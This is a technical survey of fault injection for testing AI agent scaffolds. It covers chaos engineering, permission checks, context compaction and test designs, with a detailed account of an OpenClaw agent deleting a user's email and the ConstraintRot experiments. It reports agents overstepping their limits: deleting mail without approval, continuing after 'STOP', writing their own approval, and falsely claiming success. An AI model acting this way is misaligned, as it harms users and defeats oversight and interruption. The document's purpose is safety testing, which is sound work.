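# Fault injection as a method for finding safety failures in agent scaffolding

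## What fault injection is and what it tests in an agent

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose. An engineer picks a fault, such as a slow network reply or a lost message, introduces it at a chosen moment, and compares the system's behavior with its behavior when undisturbed. Engineers have long used the method on distributed systems, where recovery code runs rarely and ordinary tests hardly touch it. Developers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

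A language model on its own produces text. The software that turns that text into action is called a "harness" in many sources and a scaffold in others. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools, manages the history of the run and enforces permissions. Scaffolds have bugs, and they depend on networks and third-party services. When a bug occurs or a network or service fails, the model may continue with incomplete or false information about its situation, and its next action may delete a file or send an email.

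### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, and a fault is dormant until it produces an error.

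Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. One trace they discuss (a trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results of a run) contains a fault, two errors and a failure. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. The fault was the agent's decision to rename the account it was using to "Alex Turner" on the user administration page instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question to somebody else. That left two errors: a wrong name in the company's user records, and a false assumption in the agent's own context that Alex had received the question. The failure was the behavior a supervisor would have seen. The agent reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting, did not clone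 the repository or start the server, and left the account with the wrong name.

Nobody injected a fault in that run, so the cause had to be found by working backwards. Wang and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs, using a language model as the annotator. They placed the origin of the failure at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom a further two-thirds of a run later. In 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare, their origin came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two labels mark slightly different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how hard it is to identify a cause from a trace.

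A tester who injects a fault knows what went in and when, but not whether it took effect. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserts errors into data-analysis runs to produce training examples. It executes each altered run to see whether the change caused a real inconsistency, and treats harmless changes as a separate class. Safety tests need the same check, because a clean result provides no evidence about the agent's safety if the fault had no effect.

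### Chaos engineering

The best-known form of fault injection comes from Netflix. After moving to rented cloud servers, the company built Chaos Monkey, which shuts down random servers while they are serving customers. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway once a week to practise changing it. Chaos Monkey ran during the business day with engineers standing by, so that weaknesses would show up then rather than at three on a Sunday morning. A companion program, Latency Monkey, delayed the replies between services. A long enough delay makes a service effectively unavailable to its callers, even though it is still running.

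Random breakage is not yet an experiment. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, an article that first appeared in *IEEE Software* in May 2016, turned the practice into a procedure:

1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, the "steady state". Netflix used the number of viewers who start a video each second.
2. State the hypothesis that this output will stay the same in a group exposed to a fault and in a control group.
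3. Introduce a fault that resembles a real event, such as a crashed server or a severed connection.
4. Look for a difference between the groups that would refute the hypothesis.

Their example is the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the video should start from the beginning, and the number of starts per second should hardly change. They recommend using past outages to choose faults, whereas lineage-driven fault injection works backwards from a successful run to the faults that could have made it fail. They also cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures resulted from mishandled non-fatal errors, which is a good reason to test error handling first.

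Netflix later automated the procedure. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the platform sends 0.15% of requests to servers where every call to one non-critical service fails immediately. Another 0.15% go to servers with the same software and no fault, and the experiment lasts 30 minutes. The platform could inject only errors and delays, but a large share of the problems inside a service appear to its caller as one or the other. The restriction is serious for agents because a model acts on the content of a reply, so a wrong reply that arrives on time can do as much harm as one that never arrives.

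The 2016 article mentions restricting an experiment to some users, but limiting the damage is not among its four principles. The 2019 version of the web page *Principles of Chaos Engineering* added it as a principle called "Minimize Blast Radius". The danger comes from working on the live system, and *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) uses this feature to distinguish chaos engineering from older fault injection, which engineers usually do offline. Production offers real inputs at full scale, at the risk of corrupted data and lost money. Tests of agents tend to be offline, with mock services and simulated mailboxes. This makes them less realistic, but it seems right, because nobody can recall a sent email, whereas a viewer who loses a bookmark has lost very little.

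The steady state does not carry over so easily either. Video starts per second is averaged over so many users that a few ruined sessions barely affect it. An average of completed tasks would hide a single unauthorised deletion in the same way. A safety test therefore needs the hypothesis that forbidden effects are no more frequent with the fault than without it.

### One tool call through a scaffold

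*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, finds the same broad architecture in Anthropic's Claude Code and in the open-source agent OpenClaw. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, and the model's first step is to read the file.

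The scaffold begins by assembling the context, which is everything the model will read. In Codex, the context is a list containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask, the user's own instructions, the current directory, and finally the request. All of it must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can take in at once. A tester can inject a size fault here by lowering the limit, padding the history until little room remains, or dropping an item from the list. Such faults also occur without a tester. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of defects in agent software, assigns 48 faults to the interface between agent framework and model provider, a class that includes overflowing context windows and truncated prompts.

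The scaffold then sends the context to the model over the network and gets back either a final message or a request for a tool call, in this case `cat README.md`, which prints the file. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can disturb this exchange at a chosen point by delaying the model's answer, cutting the connection, reporting that the user has exceeded a rate limit, or returning malformed output.

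Before the command runs, the scaffold may check it. The possible checks in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) include policy rules, validation of the command's arguments, and approval by a person. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, which has rules that allow an action, deny it, or ask the user. It also distinguishes rules written into the context, which the model may or may not follow, from rules enforced by a check outside the model, which hold whatever the model outputs. A fault that damages the context can therefore erase a written rule and leave an enforced one intact. Codex has both kinds of rule, but its sandbox covers its own shell tool and not tools from outside servers, which must provide their own guardrails.

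The check can also fail, for example because an approval service times out or a policy file doesn't load. A fail-open scaffold then lets the action through, while a fail-closed scaffold blocks it. Failing closed reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, because every outage of the check stops it, so a developer who mostly hears complaints about stalled agents has a reason to prefer failing open. Forcing a timeout shows which design a scaffold has, which ordinary tests don't show because the check completes in them.

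If the command passes, the tool runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It distinguishes timing failures, in which a result arrives late or never, from content failures, in which the result arrives but is wrong or unusable. Latency is the natural fault for the execution step. A tester can hold back the reply until the scaffold's time limit expires, even though the tool has done its work. Truncation is the natural fault for the returned result, which the scaffold adds to the model's context, where a README cut off after ten lines looks like a complete but short file.

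After a failed call, either the scaffold or the model must retry or give up. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes retry logic for transient failures among the parts of a scaffold. In conventional software, a retry repeats the same request, and the receiving service can recognise the duplicate by its attached key. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model writes the request afresh, so the new request may differ from the old one and the key may no longer match. A payment could then go out twice. At this step, a tester varies how long the fault lasts, since an error that clears after one call places quite different demands on an agent from one that never clears.

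Finally, the scaffold checks the length of the accumulated context. If it exceeds a threshold, the scaffold performs compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with something shorter or deletes them. All five coding scaffolds in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) do this. Early versions of Codex asked the model for a written summary. Codex now calls a dedicated service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. An outside tester therefore cannot check whether a standing rule (an instruction meant to hold for the whole run) has survived by reading the result, but can still observe the agent's behaviour afterwards. A tester can also lower the threshold to trigger compaction early or, in a scaffold with plain-text summaries, replace the summary with one that omits the rule.

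### Three ways to run a test

A live run starts the task from the beginning, and the model generates every step. Only the task, the tools and the settings stay the same between runs. This method is the closest to real use of those available, but it gives the tester the least control because the agent may take a different path each time. For example, a fault set for the fifth tool call may hit a file read in one run and a file deletion in the next.

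Fixed-output replay tests the scaffold without running the model. The tester feeds recorded model outputs through the scaffold again, so that with simulated tools any change in behaviour comes from the scaffold's own code. This method can test whether a permission check fails closed or whether the retry logic sends a request twice, and it takes little enough computation to repeat after every change to the software. It cannot show how a model would react to a fault, because the model produced the recorded outputs in response to the original results, and they stay the same when the results change.

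In branching replay, the tester repeats a recorded trace up to the injection point, changes something there, and lets the model continue live. Implementations differ in how they rebuild the history before that point. *ReplayRCA* (2026) re-executes every recorded action in a deterministic environment and verifies that each result matches the recording byte for byte before it changes anything. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) instead returns the recorded results, after verifying that each call corresponds to its record. This should also work with tools that would now return different results, but a file "created" before the branch may exist only in the transcript unless the tester also restores the environment. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation applies a related idea to conversations with real users.

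Live runs and branching replay share a complication. Language models generate text by sampling, that is, by drawing each token from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. A single faulty run that ends badly might have ended badly anyway. ReplayRCA handles this with what it calls a paired placebo. It puts the agent's own original action back at the same step, through the same machinery, and lets the model continue with fresh samples. The effect of a changed action is then the difference between the outcomes after the change and the outcomes after the placebo. ReplayRCA measures repairs this way, and the same subtraction works for faults:

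$$\Delta = P(\text{forbidden effect} \mid \text{fault}) - P(\text{forbidden effect} \mid \text{placebo})$$

Estimating both probabilities requires repeated runs, and many of them when failures are rare. If five independent runs show no forbidden effect, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 60 such runs to lower that bound to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

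The timing results of Seyedghorban and colleagues show why control runs need as much care as faulty ones. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition and delayed a single model call by one second. In a small demonstration with two agents, the whole run took 1.05 seconds longer on average, about as expected. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test a program together, runs with the same delay were slower by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of about 14. They interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through later steps, which may be right. But a delay does not by itself change what the model reads, and they report that the same task can unfold differently from run to run. Some of the 48 seconds, perhaps most, could be ordinary variation between ChatDev runs. Comparing two sets of undisturbed runs would show how large that variation is.

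### Safety failures and the oracle

A fault can make an agent worse at its task, make it do something forbidden, or both. Wang and colleagues describe a task by the outcome it should reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. An agent that reaches the outcome has completed the task, but it has completed it within policy only if every action was also authorised and the conditions held. Renaming the account in the Alex Turner run was unauthorised, so it would have been a safety failure even if the agent had gone on to find Alex and start the server. An agent that finds the directory unavailable, stops and reports the problem has failed at its task but has not committed a safety failure.

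High completion is no guide to safe conduct. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, gave ten combinations of model and scaffold 210 tasks with embedded permission rules, and scored both completion and adherence to the rules from 0 to 1. In the OpenClaw scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completion and 0.34 for adherence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Changing the scaffold around the same model shifted the scores too:

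| Model | Scaffold | Completion | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT-5.4 took substantially more actions in Codex, which partly explains both its higher completion and its lower adherence. These models now have successors, and the scores in the table cover the benchmark's ordinary tasks, not its injected disturbances. Still, a tester who recorded only task success would have ranked Codex above OpenClaw for ChatGPT-5.4 and missed the extra violations.

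The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run contained a failure. The simplest oracle reads the agent's closing message, but it is a poor one because the agent can report success after failing. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the user the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour that involves no attacker, has a category for such false reports. In its example, an email tool returns a sending failure and the agent then tells the user the email went out. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

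Sometimes the final message does not come from the agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. They counted these runs with a plain text search, so the count does not depend on their language-model annotator.

A better oracle checks the environment, including which files changed, which messages were sent and what the database now contains. Liu and colleagues take snapshots of the environment before and after each run. They also log every tool call, resource access and message between agents, through channels that the agents cannot manipulate. The log is necessary because an agent can read a confidential record, or pass it to the wrong recipient, and still leave the final state correct. Someone has to write down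 in advance what counts as forbidden. Their benchmark contains 11,586 entries on which role may use which tool, about 55 per task. The oracle will still miss an effect that nobody thought to forbid.

Guidance and toolkits for agent developers now include fault injection. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens, recommends experiments at least monthly, outside production and against written acceptance criteria. Its suggested criteria cover fallbacks, acceptable degradation and recovery time. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents ready-made timeouts, truncated fields and empty model replies, with an optional baseline run that has no fault. Strands' three resilience evaluators score how well the agent explains a failure, how much of the goal it still reaches and how it tries to recover. Neither set of measures counts forbidden effects,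 so a developer who wants to count them has to add a separate check.

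## The inbox deleted after a context summary, February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that the agent OpenClaw had begun deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. OpenClaw was running on a Mac mini in her home or office, and she instructed it through a chat app. The forbidden effect is clear and there is a plausible fault, but very little public evidence connects the two.

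### What Yue reported

Yue had asked the agent to go through another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", but "don't action until I tell you to". In two posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that this had been working well on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after the workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. She stopped the agent by killing the processes on the Mac mini.

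Willison describes a screenshot of a chat in which the agent posts the shell commands it is running. One has the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Another has "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asks what is going on. Over the next three minutes she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continue.

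This is good evidence that the agent issued deletion commands and continued after Yue objected, but it doesn't show what was in the agent's context at the time. The account of the lost instruction comes from Yue, and no published trace confirms it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, presents the compaction as something she "believes" happened.

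Her explanation is plausible. The agent still had a keep list, so it had retained the working details of the job, but it behaved as if the condition attached to the job did not exist. A summary focused on the task might produce that result. Other explanations also fit the screenshot. The instruction could have remained in a very long context and had too little influence on the model. A "be proactive" instruction could also have remained in the agent's configuration files, since Yue had removed every one she could find but told another user that she might have missed one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she made the request, so it may have applied that permission to the new inbox.

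The agent's apology doesn't show whether Yue's instruction was still in its context when it deleted the emails. The agent admitted violating her instructions and saved a rule to show the plan and get approval first, but only after she had asked what happened and mentioned her orders. Her question could have put a missing instruction back into its context.

Reports also disagree about the damage. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives "more than 200" emails, and Windows Central gives "hundreds". Tom's Hardware says the agent wiped the entire inbox, whereas IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says the episode "nearly resulted" in total erasure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's two posts contain no figure. The number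 can't be determined from a list of commands either, since a command may fail or match far more messages than a reader would guess. Only comparing the mailbox before and after would give the number.

### Why the toy inbox could not reveal the problem

According to OpenClaw's documentation (2026) from shortly before the incident, compaction starts when a session nears or exceeds the model's context window, so a small inbox would not trigger it.

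*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modelled on the incident, with a simulated mailbox of 460 emails. The emails total about 157,000 tokens, or some 340 each, and compaction starts at 100,000 tokens. An agent therefore gets through roughly 290 emails before the scaffold compacts its history. Fifty such emails would take up about 17,000 tokens, so if each session started afresh, an agent could tidy a 50-email inbox every day for a year without a single compaction.

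Weeks of clean runs are some evidence of how the agent behaves in short sessions. They put no bound on the rate of unapproved deletions after compaction because none of the runs included it, and more runs of the same kind would not have changed that.

The incident doesn't isolate the effect of context size. The real inbox was larger than the toy one, but it also contained different mail, and the agent may have been halfway through another job. A test has to vary the inbox's size, its contents and whether the agent is mid-task separately.

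### The incident as a four-arm test

The following design is an illustration. It uses branching replay on a simulated mailbox whose delete tool has no approval gate, so that only the model's behaviour stands between the rule and the mail. The tester records a run on a small inbox, with Yue's instruction in the first message, up to the point where the agent has read the mail. The tester then enlarges the inbox, and adds the steps in which the agent pages through the extra messages, until compaction fires. From there the model continues live in four arms:

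1. **Short:** the original trace, with the small inbox and the rule in the first message.
2. **Long:** the enlarged inbox with its full history and no compaction. The tester has to raise the compaction threshold, and the model needs a context window that can hold everything.
3. **Rule kept:** a summary replaces the history and includes the rule.
4. **Rule removed:** the same summary without the rule.

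The last two arms should start from the same summary, which the tester edits by hand, because two separately generated summaries would differ in other ways that could affect the result. Yue's request contained two safeguards, the explicit rule and the word "suggest". If the summary still describes the task as suggesting deletions, the agent has a reason not to delete anything even without the rule. The tester therefore has to remove that wording too, along with phrases such as "awaiting the user's approval".

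All four arms then receive the same neutral message, such as "Keep going". After a summary that ends in a list of emails to delete, an agent could take even this for approval. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used five phrasings, none of which authorised deletion. Varying the phrasing shows whether a result depends on a particular one.

Comparing the short and long arms isolates the effect of length, because both contain the rule, but it is much further back in the long arm. The long and rule-kept arms differ in whether compaction has taken place, so a gap between them points to an effect of compaction other than losing the rule. Compaction could even make the agent safer here, because it moves the rule closer to the end of the context. The rule-kept and rule-removed arms differ only in the rule, so comparing them tests Yue's explanation most directly. Comparing the short and rule-removed arms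 comes closest to what she experienced, but it doesn't separate the causes.

| Short | Long | Rule kept | Rule removed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Deletions | Losing the rule leads to the deletions, and preserving it would prevent them |
| None | Deletions | None | Deletions | The agent also neglects a rule buried in a long history |
| None | None | Deletions | Deletions, at a similar rate | Something else in the summary is responsible, such as a task reworded from "suggest" to "delete" |
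| Deletions | Deletions | Deletions | Deletions, at similar rates | The agent does not follow this rule reliably, with or without compaction |
| None | None | None | None | The agent waits for approval unprompted, or the edited summary still implied the rule |

Mixed results are more likely than any of these clean patterns, so each arm needs repeated runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. At a rate of 30%, ten independent runs would include at least one deletion about 97% of the time. But runs that branch from a single summary are not fully independent, so a tester should use several recorded histories.

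Even the first pattern would confirm only half of Yue's account. It would show that an agent without the rule deletes mail, but not that OpenClaw's compaction tends to drop the rule, because the tester removed it by hand. To measure how often compaction drops the rule, the tester has to leave the summaries unedited and count how many retain it. The tester can produce these summaries with less compute by lowering the compaction threshold, which can be set directly in Inspect, the evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But a lower threshold makes the test easier to pass, because rules survive compaction more often when the history is short.

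The test oracle reports a failure if the agent makes any delete call before the user approves. The tester should look for deletions in the mail server's log, because OpenClaw worked through shell commands, and a check for a tool named "delete" would miss a deletion inside a script. Only a message sent by the simulated user can count as approval, because in one of the sessions that Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. Yue's rule also covered archiving, so a stricter oracle would count every unapproved call that changes the mailbox.

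A deletion in the rule-removed arm is a safety failure because the user's prohibition still applied. The model disobeyed no instruction in its context, since the scaffold had discarded the prohibition. An enforced approval gate on the delete tool should reduce unapproved deletions to zero in all four arms.

### The ignored stop messages

Compaction doesn't explain why Yue could not stop the agent, because she sent her three orders as new messages during the deletions. This second failure needs a separate test.

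Yue's three orders probably failed to stop the agent because none matched the stop commands in OpenClaw's code. At the time, a user could end a run by sending `/stop`, or by sending one of six words alone: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. A later code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1 of OpenClaw (2026) also include "do not do that". The developers were almost certainly working from Yue's screenshot.

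A message that matched nothing on the list went into a queue. A copy of the queue documentation from January 2026, in the openskynet repository, gives the default as "collect", which holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. If Yue's installation used this default, the model did not receive her orders during the run, so the run did not test whether it would obey them.

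The default has since changed so that ordinary messages "steer" the active run, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the scaffold finishes the current batch of tool calls, adds the waiting messages to the context, and then calls the model again. This is a clear improvement, but a shell command that loops through an inbox can be a single tool call, so it could still trash every old message before the model reads the order to stop.

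To test for this failure, a tester injects a stop request while a tool loop is running. Much of the test can use fixed-output replay of a recorded series of delete calls. The tester sends one of Yue's phrases after the second call, counts the deletions that follow, and compares the count with two control runs, one with a plain "stop" and one with no message. The series should include one long command that deletes many emails, because a scaffold may block the next call but leave the current one running.

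The timing of the injection also matters. The test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sends the stop before a model request goes out, while the reply is streaming, while an approval request is open, during a slow hook (a custom script that the scaffold runs at set points), in the middle of a tool call, and during the wait before a retry. It then checks that no new tool or model request starts and that no child process is still alive. The paper's tests found an easily overlooked race condition in which a late click on "Allow" ran the step if the approval request was still on screen after the stop. Another stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found the cause, so a single pass is weak evidence. The paper recommends thirty repetitions for the phases most prone to races.

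If the scaffold passes the message on to the model, the tester has to let the model continue live to find out whether it obeys. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a server check and injected a halt notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They acknowledged the notice in all 20 runs where it arrived as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it was at the end of a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, and finishing a disk check is harmless, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would respond while deleting mail. The comparison between enforcing the halt in the scaffold and leaving it to the model is more likely to carry over. On a separate task, a scaffold that ended the loop as soon as it detected the notice stopped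 all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the model decided.

A tester therefore cannot treat an agent's acknowledgement of a stop request as evidence that it stopped. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety scenarios for agents, classifies a run as unsafe if the agent acknowledges an interruption and keeps operating, or if it resumes without explicit clearance. The tester should also record how many emails the agent deleted after the stop request and how long it took to halt, because a yes-or-no test gives the same result for one further deletion as for a thousand.

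## Experiments in which compaction removes a rule

Yue believed that compaction had dropped her instruction and that the agent deleted her email as a result. Several researchers have since staged that sequence under controlled conditions. A lost rule leads to a safety failure only if compaction drops it, a forbidden action is then within the agent's reach, and the agent takes that action. The rate of such failures is therefore a product:

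$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{lost}) \times P(\text{reachable} \mid \text{lost}) \times P(\text{taken} \mid \text{lost, reachable})$$

The experiments measure different factors and fix the others by hand, so their headline percentages can't be compared directly.

### ConstraintRot

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the whole sequence with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each simulated session opens with a rule, for example that the agent may not email anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks then lengthen the history. The final message requests a task, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer, that breaks the rule if the agent does it in the obvious way. That message includes everything the agent needs to act, so a missing address can't be the reason it complies with the rule.

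In ConstraintRot, the agent answers with one tool call, and a program checks the call's arguments for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the permitted domain or a purchase above the limit. The call is never executed, so a violation is an attempt that an approval gate in a real scaffold might have stopped.

Chen ran nine tasks three times with each of seven models in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. In one condition, the agent never receives the rule. In another, it has the rule and the full history. In a third, the scaffold compacts the history, including the rule, before the final request. The other four conditions add either a defence or hostile text, and the hostile text can make the loss of a rule more likely.

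With the rule and the full history in context, no model broke a rule in 189 episodes. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rates, at 59%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 4% and GLM-5.1 stayed at 0%. In a larger run with five of the models and twice the repetitions, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points after compaction (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

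Agents that never saw a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. DeepSeek took it more often after compaction (16 of 27 episodes, 59%) than when it never saw a rule (10 of 27, 37%). Chen suggests that a summary that keeps the task but drops the rule can be worse than never stating the rule. That may be right, but with so few episodes the difference could easily be chance.

Chen also had a language model judge whether the rule was still present in each compacted history. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had disappeared. A keyword search gave nearly the same rates, 1% and 43%. The judging is rough, since one of three judges in a cross-check marked every summary as having lost its rule, but such errors would normally shrink the difference between the two groups rather than create one. The 405 episodes come from five models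 and include the hostile conditions. The rule disappeared in 78% of them and a forbidden action was always reachable, so agents broke a rule that had disappeared in about 30% of all episodes (0.78 × 1 × 0.38).

The average over nine tasks conceals a large difference between two kinds of rule:

| Forbidden call | Kind of rule | Rise after compaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Email in a language other than English | Organisation's own | 67 |
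| Email to an outside domain | Organisation's own | 62 |
| Status report sent by email | Organisation's own | 43 |
| Purchase above $100 | Organisation's own | 43 |
| Database operation outside one region | Organisation's own | 33 |
| Deleting tables in a production database | General safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private SSH key | General safety norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | General safety norm | 0 |
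| Disabling audit logs | General safety norm | 0 |

Each figure comes from only 21 episodes, so the order within each group is unreliable. The difference between the group averages, 50 points against 6, is much more reliable. These rates imply that about 52 of the 57 violations after compaction involved an organisation's own rules. Models often refuse to hand over a social security number because of their training, whether or not the context forbids it. But a model can't learn from training that a particular company caps purchases at $100, so that rule has no effect once compaction removes it from the context.

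A tester who chooses only obviously harmful actions will find that compaction does almost no damage, because agents tend to refuse such actions even without a rule. Testers can catch this mistake by also running the task with no rule. If the agent still refuses the action, the task can't be used to detect the loss of the prohibition.

### The summarising model and the acting model

Violations correlate with the rule's absence from the summary, but a summary that drops the rule might also be worse in other ways, and those flaws might cause the violations. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, the model that had no violations after compaction. It also had none with the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it violated the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate returned to 0%.

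The long, rule-removed and rule-kept arms of the inbox test produced a pattern that supports Yue's explanation. The long arm is the least convincing because its history was only 5,900 tokens, whereas the simulated inbox agent compacted at about 100,000. GLM's good behaviour in that arm is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a rule buried in a much longer context.

GLM's 60% also raises the question of why it had scored 0% in the main experiment. In that experiment each model summarised its own history and then acted on the summary. Chen separated the two jobs by giving each of three models the summaries written by all three, on the five tasks with organisation-specific rules. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, with 15 episodes in each cell:

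| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Every agent is fairly safe when it works from GLM's summaries (the GLM row). GLM's violation rate rises from 7% with its own summaries to 53% with any other model's (the GLM column). GLM had looked robust in the main experiment because its summaries kept the rule.

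In this panel, the summariser affects the violation rate more than the agent does, but the agent clearly matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5 of 15, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Averaged over the three summarisers, the violation rates are 55% for DeepSeek as the agent, 38% for GLM and 29% for Claude. Chen's conclusion that violations track the summariser and not the agent is therefore stronger than the table supports. In terms of the product above, the summariser largely determines how often the rule is lost, and the agent influences what happens once it is lost.

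A test result therefore applies only to the combination of summarising model and acting model that was tested. Some scaffolds use a smaller, cheaper model for summaries than for the work, and a developer may replace either one without considering it a safety change. Testing only the acting model would not show that a new summariser is worse at preserving rules.

### Summary length, strategy and framework

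ConstraintRot's main runs used a tight word limit for summaries. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. For DeepSeek, violations rose from 20% to 65%. Fifteen words is barely enough to state the task, so the 7% violation rate at 300 words is a better guide to what happens with an ordinary summary, at least for a history this short.

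The violation rate also depends on the method of compaction. It was 38% when only the most recent messages were kept, 36% with a hierarchical summary, and 26% with a plain summary by a language model. A method that keeps the beginning and the end of the history had a rate of 0%, but ConstraintRot always puts its rules at the start. This method would not protect a rule that a user adds halfway through a session.

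Rule losses also accumulate over repeated compaction, with violations rising from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds. A summary of a summary can contain only what the earlier one kept, so a dropped rule stays dropped unless someone restates it.

To find out whether the effect depended on the benchmark's own compaction code, Chen repeated the test with components from real agent frameworks, 20 episodes at a time:

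| Framework component | Acting model | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with a summarising step | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% |
| LangMem's summarisation component | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95% |
| LangMem's summarisation component | GLM-5.1 | 70% |
| AutoGen's message buffer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% |

LangMem is a memory library from the developers of LangGraph, and AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. AutoGen's buffer keeps a fixed number of recent messages, so an early rule always drops out, and the AutoGen runs tested only how the model reacted. The LangMem and AutoGen runs show that ordinary, published components can produce the failure. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because most use DeepSeek, one of the two most affected models.

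All of these tests put the rule where compaction could rewrite it. Many frameworks protect the system message, the block of developer instructions at the top of the context. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for instance, has compaction strategies that preserve system messages. Chen measured the effect of this protection by putting the same rules in different places. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but violations rose by 50 points when it was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output. A company that builds its own agent can usually put its rules in a protected system message, but someone who types a condition into a chat, as Yue did, usually can't.

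### FORGE-BENCH and the available action

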